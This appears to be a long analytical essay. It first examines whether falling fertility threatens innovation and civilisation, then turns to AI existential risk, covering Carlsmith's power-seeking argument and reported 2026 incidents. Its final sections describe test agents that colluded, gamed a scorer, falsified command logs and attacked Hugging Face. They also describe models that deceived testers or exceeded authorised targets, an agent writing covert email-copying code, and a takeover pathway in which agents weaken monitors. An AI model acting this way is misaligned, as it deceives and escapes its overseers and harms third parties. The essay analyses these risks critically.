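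In the paper's closing remarks, which Sawyer (2026) reposted in *New Paper*, they expect a small rebound as women stop postponing births, but little further rise without a large change in society. They guess that East Asia will stay near one child per woman and northern Europe near 1.5, and that only very religious societies are likely to sustain 1.8. They add that AI or a change in the population's make-up could alter all of this. Wolfgang Lutz and Guillaume Marois also found no support for the idea that fertility rebounds as countries develop, according to IIASA, the research institute near Vienna where both work, but they are much less worried because they think persistently low fertility can be sustainable.

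Spears and colleagues report that the statisticians Adrian Raftery and Hana Ševčíková estimate a 90% chance that world fertility will be below replacement in 2250, and the same chance for 2300. Raftery and Ševčíková's median forecast for both years is 1.72 children per woman. Geruso and Spears describe this as a forecast that fertility will stay low throughout, which goes slightly further than a forecast for two particular years.

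The 90% figure also depends on the model, in which fertility in low-fertility countries fluctuates around a long-run average estimated from past experience, as in the UN's method. This is sensible for the next few decades, but over nearly three centuries it leaves little room for a change in who is having children, which is the basis of the main objection.

### Children of large families

Large families produce a disproportionate share of the next generation. In the example of 100 women who average 1.8 children, the average child grows up in a family of 2.33 children, because a mother of four adds four children to that average and a childless woman adds none. If people tend to have families of similar size to their parents', whether through genes, religion or habit, fertility should gradually rise.

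*The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely in the foreseeable future* (Collins and Page, 2019) replaces the UN's assumption of a fixed long-run average fertility rate with a model in which people partly inherit the tendency to have more children. In this model, fertility rises again in countries where it is now low, and world population ends up larger than the UN projects.

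Even weak inheritance would matter if it continued for long enough. If each generation moved only a tenth of the way from the average woman's family size to the average child's, fertility would rise from 1.80 to about 1.85 in the first generation and return to replacement in about five generations, or 150 years. By then a population of 10 billion would have fallen to about 6.5 billion, a serious decline but far from extinction. This calculation assumes that nothing else pushes fertility down in the meantime, as other factors have for the past 60 years.

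The economist Robin Hanson expects insular religious communities with many children, such as the Amish and ultra-Orthodox Jews, to keep growing while the rest of the world's population shrinks, until they replace today's dominant culture. The political scientist Eric Kaufmann has made a related argument about religious fundamentalists. North America has about 400,000 Amish, a number that has been doubling roughly every 20 years. If that continued, there would be about 13 million in a century and 410 million in two. If everyone else meanwhile had 1.66 children per woman, world population would fall from 10 billion to a low of about 2.7 billion after about 200 years and then start to rise.

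Arenberg and colleagues (2022) replied in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*. Geruso and Spears, two of the paper's co-authors, summarise its argument as two conditions. A group must keep its fertility well above two, and most of its children must stay in the group and have large families themselves. Ignoring converts, a group grows only if:

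fertility × share of children who stay > replacement level

A group that averages six children per woman can lose more than half of them and still grow, but one that averages 2.5 has to keep about 83%. Geruso and Spears argue that the groups now called high-fertility are mostly of the second kind, since the term used to mean six children and now often means 2.5. They compared 16 groups in India, divided by education, region and religion, and found fertility falling in all of them. Studies of parents and children find that family size runs in families, but only slightly. Geruso and Spears cite one estimate that differences in fertility between families raise average fertility by about 4% in populations where women have fewer than three children.

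They also doubt that a small community can keep its discipline once it has hundreds of millions of members, and they ask where so many Amish would live. The speed of Hanson's scenario depends on whether that discipline lasts. Geruso and Spears cite simulations by Warren in which a small group with consistently very high fertility takes around seven centuries to have a major effect on world population, and still has only a modest effect in 2300. That is much slower than doubling every 20 years would suggest, so the world's population could decline for a few centuries first.

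Arenberg and colleagues are right that inheritance does not guarantee a recovery. The title of their paper claims only this and leaves open whether a recovery will happen. That is not enough to show that humanity will die out. Low fertility would cause extinction only if no group on Earth, however small or isolated, kept meeting both conditions over many centuries. The Amish have met them for generations while living next to one of the world's richest societies, which counts against the idea that modern life eventually stops every group from doing so. However, the population could easily go through a long decline to 2 or 3 billion before any such group grew large enough to stop it.

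### What pro-birth policies have achieved

Governments have mostly failed to raise fertility for long. Geruso and Spears say that no policy has brought a low-fertility country's birth rate back to a level that would keep its population stable. That includes coercive policies, which they say have ruined lives without clearly changing the long-run trend.

Payments can still make the annual figures jump. In their later article, *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, Geruso and Spears (2026) write that pro-birth policies can have large effects on annual fertility without much changing the number of children women have over their lives. A bonus may persuade a couple to have their second child at 31 instead of 33. The birth then appears in the statistics two years early, but the family ends up no larger. In the earlier example of women who will have 1.8 children each but keep postponing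 them, a policy that only ended the postponement would raise the annual rate from 1.62 to 1.8, an 11% rise with no increase in family size. A government should therefore wait for lifetime figures before it claims success, even though most governments will have left office by then.

Singapore has committed nearly S$7 billion ($5.5 billion) to marriage and parenthood incentives in its 2026 financial year. Its fertility rate nevertheless fell from 1.24 a decade ago to 0.97 in 2024 and a record low of 0.87 in 2025, Aris reports. Large incentives did not stop the fall, but they may still have had an effect, because nobody knows how low the rate would have gone without them. Singapore is therefore not the "control group" Aris calls it for the theory that people would have more children if they could afford them, since a control group does not get the treatment. South Korea's rate has risen for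 two years in a row but is still only around 0.8, and the rise is too recent to tell whether people are having more children or just having them sooner.

A policy can be useful without restoring replacement fertility. Raising fertility from 1.66 to 1.86 children per woman would still leave it below replacement, but the population would take about 190 years to halve instead of 93. No government has reliably achieved a lasting increase of that size from a low level, and Geruso and Spears think researchers first need to understand why fertility is falling almost everywhere. They compare the study of depopulation today to climate science half a century ago, when scientists could measure the problem but had no workable way to solve it.

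## What fewer people would mean for knowledge, wealth and resilience

If women everywhere averaged 1.66 children, world population would eventually shrink by about 0.74% a year, halving every 93 years. People could live well with a smaller population, so the decline matters for civilisation only if it takes away something a complex society needs. Economists have suggested three such losses: fewer people would find fewer new ideas, smaller markets could not support specialised industries, and fewer people would be left to resist a disaster or rebuild after one.

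### How ideas depend on the number of people

Only a few people can use a machine at once, but everyone can use the same idea. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, builds his model on this difference. More people find more ideas, and each idea can make everyone richer. Output per person therefore rises with the stock of knowledge, which grows like this:

yearly growth rate of knowledge = a constant × population^λ ÷ knowledge^β

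λ (lambda) measures how much extra people help. If it is 1, twice as many people make knowledge grow twice as fast; a lower value allows for people duplicating one another's work. β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If it is 3, then once knowledge has doubled, the same number of people can expand it at only an eighth of the earlier rate.

If population shrinks at a steady rate, knowledge approaches a ceiling:

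ceiling = today's knowledge × (1 + βg ÷ λη)^(1/β)

Here g is today's growth rate of knowledge and η (eta) is the yearly rate of population decline. With g = 1%, η = 0.74%, λ = 1 and β = 3, the bracket comes to 1 + 0.03 ÷ 0.0074 = 5.05. Its cube root is 1.72, so knowledge would level off at 1.72 times today's level. In Jones's own example, population falls by 1% a year and incomes stop rising at 60% to 90% above today's. The range comes from two pairs of values for λ and β, both based on case studies of how hard ideas are to find.

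The table shows the formula's results for a population that starts at 10 billion and shrinks by 0.74% a year, and for one that stays at 10 billion. Today's knowledge is set to 1.

| Years from now | Shrinking population | Its knowledge | Knowledge if population stays constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.8 billion | 1.46 | 1.59 |
| 200 | 2.3 billion | 1.60 | 1.91 |
| 300 | 1.1 billion | 1.66 | 2.15 |
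| 500 | 250 million | 1.70 | 2.52 |
| 1,000 | 6 million | 1.72 | 3.14 |

Low birth rates make little difference to knowledge in the first century. Progress slows in both scenarios because ideas get harder to find, and the world with a shrinking population ends the century with only 8% less knowledge than the world with a constant one. After 500 years, it has about a third less.

Jones writes that knowledge would get halfway to its ceiling in 85 to 133 years. His formula gives those figures for a population falling by 0.5% a year, but his example uses 1%, which gives 49 to 73 years. At 0.74%, with the values used above, the formula gives about 63 years, so the slowdown would come sooner than he suggests.

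People would be richer than we are in the outcome Jones calls an "Empty Planet". In his comments on Jones's paper, also titled *The End of Economic Growth?*, Kortum (2022) imagined the last million people on Earth and was "not sure I care if they’re only 2.7 times richer than us". The 2.7 comes from a version of the model in which ideas do not get harder to find. The remark is flippant but fair, because a society that knows more than ours has not collapsed. It has stopped progressing, which is an existential loss only if it is permanent.

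In the model, stagnation is permanent only if the population never stops shrinking. Jones stresses that a small population differs from a shrinking one, because any constant number of people keeps adding ideas, however slowly. If the decline in the table stopped after 300 years, at about 1.1 billion people, knowledge would slowly start to rise again and would pass twice today's level about a thousand years later. This supports Ord's view that a world of a billion people could keep developing, although it would take far longer than he may have had in mind.

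### What happens if people forget

Jones assumes that knowledge is never lost. He acknowledges that some declining civilisations have lost fundamental ideas, and that a steady loss would make living standards fall instead of levelling off. He mentions two cases discussed by the economist Michael Kremer. The people of Tasmania lost technologies over thousands of years, and the small population of nearby Flinders Island died out. Kremer thought such losses were probably of limited importance for the world as a whole.

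Even slow forgetting would change the result considerably. If people in the example above lost 0.15% of their knowledge every year, knowledge would peak at a third above today's level after about 140 years, then fall below today's level after nearly 500 years. A constant population that forgot at the same rate would level off at almost 1.9 times today's level, because it would always have enough people to replace what it lost.

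No one has measured how fast a modern society would lose knowledge, so 0.15% is only an illustration. Geruso and Spears accept that better information technology might preserve knowledge faster than a shrinking population loses it. Unlike the Tasmanians, who had to rely on memory, a smaller modern world would inherit libraries and computers, though written instructions are less useful once nobody practises the skill they describe. Loss of knowledge is both the most plausible and the least studied way for Jones's comfortable stagnation to turn into decline.

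### A deadline for raising the birth rate

Jones also argues that people have fewer children than would be best for everyone, because parents don't take into account the ideas their children might give to strangers. This supports policies to encourage births, but in his model they can come too late.

As the population falls, knowledge keeps accumulating, so each additional person's ideas add less and less to what people already know. Eventually those ideas no longer justify the time it takes to raise more children. In Jones's main example, where the population shrinks by 0.5% a year, this happens when productivity growth drops to about 0.1% a year. After that, even the best policy leads to an empty planet.

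In Jones's equations, the deadline is about 240 years away if productivity growth starts at 1% a year. It also depends on what "best" means. He judges policies by the welfare of a typical family line, which cares about its own consumption and its number of descendants. A later society that valued people for other reasons could still decide to have more of them.

### Hanson's pause in innovation

Robin Hanson has hopes for the Amish, but he is more pessimistic about the period before any such group took over. In *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate*, he argues that innovation depends on the size of the economy. People find the easiest improvements first, but a richer world with better tools can attempt harder ones, and he thinks these effects have roughly cancelled out. If the world economy fell to a quarter of its peak, innovation would fall to a quarter or less.

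One reader objected that innovation could slow without stopping. Hanson answered that innovation should be judged by how much each period adds to everything that came before. The latest period accounts for a large share of all economic activity in history when the economy is growing, but that share falls towards zero when the economy shrinks. The percentage that new ideas add to the existing stock also falls towards zero.

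In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, he estimates how much innovation is left. Suppose the economy has been doubling every D years and suddenly starts halving every H years. All its output from then on, for ever, would equal what continued growth would have produced in:

D × log₂(1 + H ÷ D) years

With a doubling time of 24 years and a halving time of 93, that comes to 55 years' worth of innovation at the familiar pace. Hanson adds about 30 years for the growth he expects before the decline, for a total of about 85. His own examples give 58 to 92 years, and he concludes that the world should expect no more than a century's worth before a pause that could last many centuries. These "years" measure an amount of innovation, which could take much longer to arrive.

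Hanson's estimate allows more growth than Jones's. The world economy would double about three and a half times in 85 years at the old pace, although population growth accounts for part of the past doublings. The two estimates differ mainly because Hanson does not expect ideas to get harder to find overall.

Both men assume that the past link between people and innovation will continue. Another of Hanson's readers thought that innovation had mostly allowed the population to grow, rather than the reverse. He or she suggested that much better institutions could get more innovation out of a tenth as many people. If causation ran in both directions, the historical record would exaggerate how much innovation a well-educated, shrinking population would lose.

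### Markets too small for specialists

Fewer people also means fewer customers. Designing a new medicine costs the same however many people need it. If the design costs $1 billion, each patient's share rises from $10 to $100 when the number of patients falls from 100 million to 10 million. If there are too few patients, companies do not develop the medicine at all.

Geruso and Spears argue similarly that a large economy can support workers who spend their lives on one narrow skill, and that together those workers know far more than any individual could. They think a much smaller population could probably still make toasters, but they are less sure it could have produced the new kind of vaccine that arrived in time for Covid, since it would have far fewer molecular biologists. Hanson also expects companies to give up some efficiencies by choosing methods that are cheap to set up but expensive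 per item, and by continuing to patch old, complicated systems instead of replacing them.

Small countries such as Denmark, with about six million people, can specialise and grow rich because they trade with the rest of the world. The world as a whole has no outside trading partners, so their success does not show that a much smaller world population could stay as rich.

No one knows how small the world economy can get before it loses an industry. Around 1930, roughly 2 billion people were enough to support cars, aircraft and telephone networks. At 1.66 children per woman, the population would take more than 200 years to fall from 10 billion to that level. This is reassuring about industrial society in general, but less so about the most complex modern products, such as computer chips, which depend on a far longer chain of specialists than anything people made in 1930.

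If the population shrank, each person would inherit more buildings and machines, but the gain would not last because people would soon have to pay to replace them. Jones points out that physical capital wears out at 3% to 5% a year or more, while population is likely to fall by 1% a year or less.

### Fewer people to meet a disaster

Geruso and Spears imagine an asteroid that will kill everyone unless humanity pays to deflect it, to show why population size matters for survival. The mission costs the same however many people it saves. If incomes are equal, a 0.1% tax on 10 billion people raises twice as much as a 50% tax on 10 million. The same reasoning applies to removing the carbon dioxide left in the air once emissions stop, because a smaller population would have fewer resources to remove the same amount.

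The asteroid example illustrates the principle well but is a poor guide to the size of the risk. At 1.66 children per woman, the population would take more than 900 years to fall from 10 billion to 10 million. Ord also estimates that natural disasters make up a tiny part of the danger. Geruso and Spears deliberately ignore threats whose likelihood depends on population size, though these include the largest ones. A smaller population would have fewer people who might build a deadly pathogen but also fewer who could develop a vaccine, so it is unclear whether depopulation makes an engineered pandemic more dangerous.

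A smaller population would also have fewer survivors after a disaster that killed a given share of humanity. But the extra danger of extinction is small until the population is very small. To leave fewer than 5,000 survivors, a disaster would have to kill more than 99.99995% of 10 billion people, 99.9995% of 1 billion or 99.95% of 10 million. The danger would rise sooner if the remaining people lived in only a few regions, since one local disaster could then reach most of them.

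Rebuilding may therefore be the more serious problem. Survivors of a disaster would need people who can run a power grid or make medicines, and a smaller world would have fewer experts in every field even before the disaster. Geruso and Spears note that in *What We Owe the Future*, Will MacAskill mentions depopulation in connection with economic stagnation and the lock-in of values. That seems the right context, because the evidence that low birth rates could halt progress is much stronger than the evidence that they could kill everyone.

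The research initiative that Spears directs was founded with a $10 million grant from Musk, according to *Population collapse?* (Nater, 2025), a critique of Geruso and Spears's later book. The grant has no bearing on whether their arithmetic is right, but it means Musk cannot treat their work as fully independent support for his fears.

### What education and research can make up for

Many demographers are much less worried. In a 2026 commentary summarised by IIASA, Guillaume Marois and Wolfgang Lutz argue that a population's make-up matters more to the economy than its size does. A country can be better off with fewer births if its people are better educated, more of them have jobs and each worker produces more. Parents and governments can also invest more in each child. Marois and Lutz advise governments to adapt pensions and labour markets to low fertility instead of trying to raise it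 back to 2.1 children per woman.

The demographer Vegard Skirbekk (2023) points out in *Low, but not too low, fertility can represent a positive development* that the world's ten largest economies all have fertility below replacement. In Germany and Italy it has been low for decades. Older people are healthier and more capable than forecasts of economic ruin assume. In the European Union, 91% of people over 65 can manage basic daily activities without major difficulty.

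These are strong answers to the claim that an ageing country must become poor, but weaker answers to Jones, because ideas cross borders. Italy can use discoveries from anywhere, so its prosperity does not show what would happen if the number of researchers fell worldwide. People in rich countries also tend to have fewer children, so the link between wealth and low fertility is not evidence that low fertility makes countries rich.

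Skirbekk adds that low fertility is historically normal if one counts only children who survive. For most of history, women had about two children who lived long enough to become parents, which kept the population roughly steady. By his figures, surviving births in Europe and North America are now about a quarter below replacement, which would halve a population in roughly 72 years without migration. Skirbekk recognises this difference and says that preventing generations from shrinking too quickly has economic advantages.

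A shrinking population could also put more of its people into research. *A shrinking global population could slow technological progress*, from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), reports Jones's view that this helped greatly in the 20th century but that each additional researcher is likely to contribute less. The share of people in research also cannot rise for ever. In the example above, doubling research effort would raise the ceiling on knowledge from 1.72 to 2.09 times today's level, which would make up for one halving of the population, or 93 years of decline.

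Jones makes a similar point about schooling. Sixteen years of education can bring each generation to a high level, but the next generation starts again from nothing. Education could make up for falling numbers indefinitely only if the same years of study produced ever more capable people, and he knows of no evidence that they do.

The world still has a lot of unused talent. *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* raises the question of how many gifted researchers the world has missed because of poverty in China and India and barriers to women inventors. The same post reproduces a 2021 comment by Leopold Aschenbrenner that temporary sources supplied about 1.7 of the 2 percentage points of yearly American growth since the 1950s. Temporary gains can evidently last for generations, and poorer countries have barely begun to make some of them. Such gains could plausibly offset depopulation for a century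 or two, but growth would still have a limit.

### If machines find the ideas

Artificial intelligence could remove the limit, because people can copy software much faster than they can raise and educate a child. Jones names it as one way for growth to continue while population falls. Hanson agrees that sufficiently cheap AI with human-level abilities would prevent the long pause he describes, though he thinks it will be hard to build in time. Geruso and Spears doubt that anyone should be confident that AI will solve the problem within 300 years.

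How much a shrinking population limits research depends largely on whether AI helps researchers or replaces them. If AI makes every researcher ten times as productive and then stops improving, the ceiling rises from 1.72 to about 3.5 times today's level, but there is still a limit because research effort keeps falling with the number of people. If AI can do the whole job, research effort can grow with the number of computers, and births no longer limit it.

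Even then, if ideas get harder to find at the rate assumed above, keeping knowledge growing at 1% a year would require 3% more research effort every year. With population falling by 0.74% a year, AI would have to raise research effort per person by about 3.7% a year, doubling it roughly every 19 years. An early burst of discoveries would not show that AI could keep this up. Some research also depends on clinical trials, large instruments or human approval, which could become the new limit on growth if they did not speed up too.

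The Forecasting Research Institute's forecasts put AGI earlier, relative to population decline, than Hanson or Geruso and Spears expected. Its median dates, which assume that AGI arrives this century, are before even the earliest projected population peak. If these forecasts are roughly right, machines able to do most professional work will exist before the world's population starts to fall.

If AI replaces researchers and workers, the argument from ideas loses nearly all its force, and so does most of the argument from specialisation. A smaller market can still support a new medicine if AI makes it cheap enough to design. There would still be a danger of having few survivors after a disaster, and those survivors might depend on machines they could not repair. Geruso and Spears also hold that the loss of billions of good lives would be bad in itself, a view they set aside in this argument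 and one that AI would not weaken.

If AI can't make up for the loss of researchers, Jones's ceiling on knowledge still applies. Knowledge would slowly level off, at a higher level than today's, unless people forgot faster than they discovered. Population decline could end civilisation only if it continued for many centuries without a lasting recovery in births.

Hanson warns that deliberately slowing AI would make it harder to develop before the pause in innovation. This is a weak reason to hurry. If the population were falling by 0.74% a year, a 20-year delay would leave the world with about 14% fewer people, and therefore fewer potential researchers. The decline has not yet begun, so a delay starting now would mean a smaller loss. A delay could be well worth it if it made people less likely to lose control of the AI meant to replace human researchers.

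## How misaligned AI could end human control

An AI that can do a researcher's whole job may also be able to resist the people who run it, which is dangerous if the AI is misaligned. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes misalignment from deliberate misuse. Musk's example of an AI that orders a nuclear launch would be misalignment if nobody wanted the launch, and misuse if a government had told the AI to order it.

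### From the wrong aims to a loss of control

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, set out the argument as a chain of steps in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). The chain begins with AI systems that have three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. They make plans and carry them out. They also model the world well enough to work out what they could gain from having power over people, unlike a chess program, which makes plans only about the board.

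Training could give such a system the wrong aims because developers do not write its aims directly. They adjust the system until it scores well on some measure, and several aims can produce the same score. Suppose a company trains an AI to handle complaints and rewards it whenever a customer clicks "resolved". The AI may learn to solve problems or to pester customers until they click. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) describes two ways for this to go wrong. The measure may be a poor substitute for what people want, or the system may acquire an aim that differs from the measure.

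Greater intelligence would not correct a misaligned AI's goals. Carlsmith points out that if someone builds a program to lose at chess, making it more intelligent will not lead it to try to win.

The system could then seek power, because money, computers and staying switched on help with almost any ambitious aim (this is called instrumental convergence). This requires only that the system's aims conflict with what people want, not that it hates them or is conscious. A system whose aims reach only a few minutes ahead has much less reason to seek power, since it would gain little from power that takes years to acquire.

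Companies might still deploy a misaligned system because it is useful and seems safe. A system that can tell a test from real use may behave well in the test in order to be deployed. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists this awareness as a separate condition of the argument. Carlsmith thinks such deception is possible but requires rather specific incentives. Companies could also misjudge a system, or knowingly take a risk because a competitor is about to.

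Governments can add to that pressure. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that if the United States and China raced to build the most powerful AI, both would neglect safety. They note that China does not yet seem determined to race.

Once a misaligned system is in use, people have to overcome its resistance to correct it. Unlike radioactive contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not plan to spread, a capable AI might copy itself, hide what it is doing or make itself too useful to turn off. In the last step, people permanently fail to regain control.

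Ord based much of his estimate on the way humans came to dominate other animals. Carlsmith finds the comparison suggestive but weak. Chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people can choose how they build and train AI.

### Extinction, disempowerment and how fast they could come

People might live comfortably in a world run by AI systems but have no way to change how those systems run it. Carlsmith, like Ord, counts this loss of control as an existential catastrophe if it is permanent.

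Extinction requires a further event after the loss of control, such as a conflict over energy and raw materials that AI systems win. In Growiec and Prettner's scenarios, extinction can happen immediately after a takeover or much later, for example when the AI gains a new ability. People who survived the loss of control would therefore not be safe, because they could no longer prevent extinction.

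Humans could lose control quickly or slowly. In a sudden takeover, AI systems seize computers, weapons or institutions before anyone can organise a response. In a gradual one, people hand over their influence voluntarily. For example, a company lets AI make its purchasing decisions because the AI is faster and cheaper, and competitors that keep people in charge lose business. If enough companies do this, they may end up trading mainly with one another's AI systems, and nobody could take back control without cutting off goods that everyone depends on. Grey and Segerie add that people may lose the skills to run things themselves.

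A gradual loss of control gives people many chances to stop, but stopping always means giving something up now, while the danger is always some way off. Control can also be lost this way without any single AI system seeking power. Carlsmith's estimate excludes scenarios that do not centre on power-seeking, so it does not cover the whole danger from AI.

Growiec and Prettner expect any takeover to be irreversible, because AI abilities would keep growing faster than human ones and software is easy to copy. Irreversibility is plausible if the system is already far ahead of people, but less plausible if it still depends on them to run its power stations and make its chips.

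### Carlsmith's six probabilities

In April 2021 Carlsmith estimated the chance of each step by 2070, assuming all earlier steps had happened. The table gives his figures and the running product. The last two columns show how the final result changes if that step's chance alone is ten percentage points lower or higher.

| Step | Chance | Chance of getting this far | Result if 10 points lower | Result if 10 points higher |
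|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 4.5% | 5.8% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
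| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 4.6% | 5.4% (at 100%) |

Changing one of the chances by ten points has little effect on the result, but changing several has a large one. Lowering each of the first five by ten points gives 1.8%, and raising each by ten points gives 12%. Carlsmith tried low and high values for his premises and got results from about 1% to about 40%. He also admitted that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

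His two 40% figures reflect different doubts. He thought it might not be so hard to train out most of a system's tendency to seek power, particularly if developers kept control over what it could do after release. He also stressed that $1 trillion of damage, about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina, falls far short of ending human power. By his figures, people would more likely than not regain control even after failures on that scale.

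By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Setting the first two steps of his original calculation to 100% raises the result to 9.9%, so someone who is certain that companies will build such systems can get close to his new estimate without being more pessimistic about alignment. Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy in 2025 to help Anthropic design the character of its Claude models. Anthropic has a large stake in the question, but he published both estimates years before he joined.

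Others have used the same steps and reached different results. Rohin Shah, who had also reworked Fodor's estimate, put in his own numbers before looking at Carlsmith's. He reported in the Alignment Newsletter that he got 3%, then adjusted it to about 4%. He was somewhat more optimistic than Carlsmith about remedies, but considered the difference tiny compared with the uncertainty.

*Eli's review of Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?* objects that the structure of Carlsmith's argument lowers estimates of the risk. Carlsmith asks whether a series of things will go wrong, but one could equally ask whether humanity will reach a state in which catastrophe is very unlikely. If reaching that state requires five successes, each with an 80% chance, the chance that at least one fails is 67%. Neither framing is neutral, and the second exaggerates the danger if people can recover from a failure.

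Carlsmith tried to guard against this with a shorter, three-step version, assigning the steps probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. This version also gives about 5%, but he deliberately kept the two consistent, so the second estimate does not independently support the first.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In 2021 most of this argument was speculation about systems that did not exist. By 2026 companies were using AI agents that could work on a task for days, and some of the agents' behaviour resembled the middle steps of the argument.

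The most serious known case began in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 of the agents discovered a way to communicate. In less than a week they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and data.

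The agents were trying to pass their test. Many had tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the test, and they had already worked out how to produce the right answers without solving them. Their written reasoning shows that they assumed an automated scorer would also check their method. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, but the agents looked for ways to fool the scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how it worked.

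The agents' behaviour was worse than ordinary cheating in several ways. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their task. Some ruined their own chances of passing to gather information for the others. About 7% of the records METR examined contained false entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another, although the false entries METR found were small trials. According to the newsletter Platformer, only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none did.

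The 1,200 agents were a small minority of all the agents in the test, and many had been set impossible tasks, so the figure of 700 out of 1,200 does not mean that most AI agents would join an attack. METR's investigators had only six days on site and relied heavily on AI to read the records. They did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

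The incident bears on Carlsmith's argument because it is good evidence that a system can seek access, information and concealment without being told to, when these help it achieve another goal. It is much weaker evidence that systems have lasting aims. The agents acted to get a passing score, and nothing METR reports suggests they had a plan for afterwards.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, drew a more alarming conclusion. Writing for herself in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she judged the incident "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating known six months earlier. In her account of how the rest might happen, agents establish a hidden presence inside an AI company, weaken the systems that monitor them and draw in newer models. The company hands over more and more of its work until the agents control how it develops AI. By then governments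 and armed forces may depend on the same systems. She thought agents would probably be capable of the first stage within six months.

Cotra's "50%" is her judgement of how far behaviour has moved, not a probability, and the second half of the distance may be much harder than the first. One reader of her post suggested a simpler explanation, that the agents were just trying very hard to complete a task. This is probably true, but the danger remains, because the argument depends only on a system that tries hard and finds power useful.

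### Other findings from 2026

In late September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The model was worse at staying within its instructions, and internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor, including inaccurate accounts of what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It had also become better at finishing difficult tasks (Digital Trends, *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*). OpenAI's head of safety systems said it was hard to balance persistence against restraint. If training for one tends to weaken the other, safe systems will be harder to build than useful ones, a step in Carlsmith's argument to which he gave a 40% probability.

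The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, had shown a similar problem. In simulated tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, it carried out unauthorised attacks in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. In some runs it continued after explicit instructions about which targets were allowed. But the institute ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation. The percentages are therefore more useful for comparing the two models than for predicting what either would do in ordinary use.

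Such behaviour goes beyond one test. METR has counted 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* describes another case, which OpenAI disclosed on 18 November. An agent wrote programs to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI suspected, but was not sure, that this was a side effect of safety training meant to make its models resist malicious instructions.

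### Where the evidence runs out

These incidents support the claims that people can build capable planning systems, that companies want to use them, and that training can produce behaviour nobody intended. They do not show that any AI has kept a hidden aim for months or years while appearing loyal. Such an aim would be hard to detect, which is a reason for uncertainty but not evidence that one exists.

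No known incident has caused close to $1 trillion in damage or forced people to give up trying to regain control. In the same Hindustan Times article, the computer scientist Stuart Russell called the July events a "significant loss of control", since the agents had also taken over part of OpenAI's own computing systems. A United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control as any situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI. Russell is right by that definition, but the loss was temporary. Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July. OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity in its own systems until 19 July, a long delay given that the agents work around the clock.

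There is no direct evidence that humans would permanently lose power, and any such evidence would come too late to use. Estimates for this step rest on reasoning about how well people would respond, and many of the sceptics' best arguments apply to it.

### The sceptics' case

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, argues that language models will never reach human-level intelligence because they learn mostly from text and have a poor grasp of the physical world. If he is right, the systems Carlsmith describes could be much further away than AI companies claim. Halving the 65% for the first step would halve the final estimate to 2.6%.

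That would reduce the danger before 2070 but not remove it. LeCun doubts language models, not machine intelligence in general, and he is working on alternatives himself. The agents in the July attack were also built on language models, and they carried out a complicated operation over several days. But breaking into computers is very different from running a factory or an army, so LeCun's doubt about the physical world still counts against a sudden takeover. It counts less against a gradual one, in which people supply the factories and armies.

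In a 2019 essay, *Don't Fear the Terminator*, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that the urge to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence, so machines would not have it unless people built it in. They are probably right about the urge, but instrumental convergence can lead to similar behaviour without it, and the July agents did not need it to break into a company.

Other critics doubt that AI could improve itself too fast for people to react. Rendall and colleagues cite the philosopher David Thorstad as among the strongest of these critics, and also mention the objection that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change anything. These are good objections to scenarios in which an AI goes from harmless to all-powerful within days. But Carlsmith's argument does not depend on such a leap, and he would still expect trouble if progress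 were slower and nobody had solved the underlying technical problem.

Perhaps the most persuasive reason to doubt that misaligned AI will end human control is that people correct their mistakes. Dangerous AI would probably cause smaller disasters first, and companies, courts and governments all have reasons to prevent larger ones. In 2026, OpenAI withheld a model it could have sold, let outside investigators examine an embarrassing failure and paused training of its most capable systems, which partly supports this argument.

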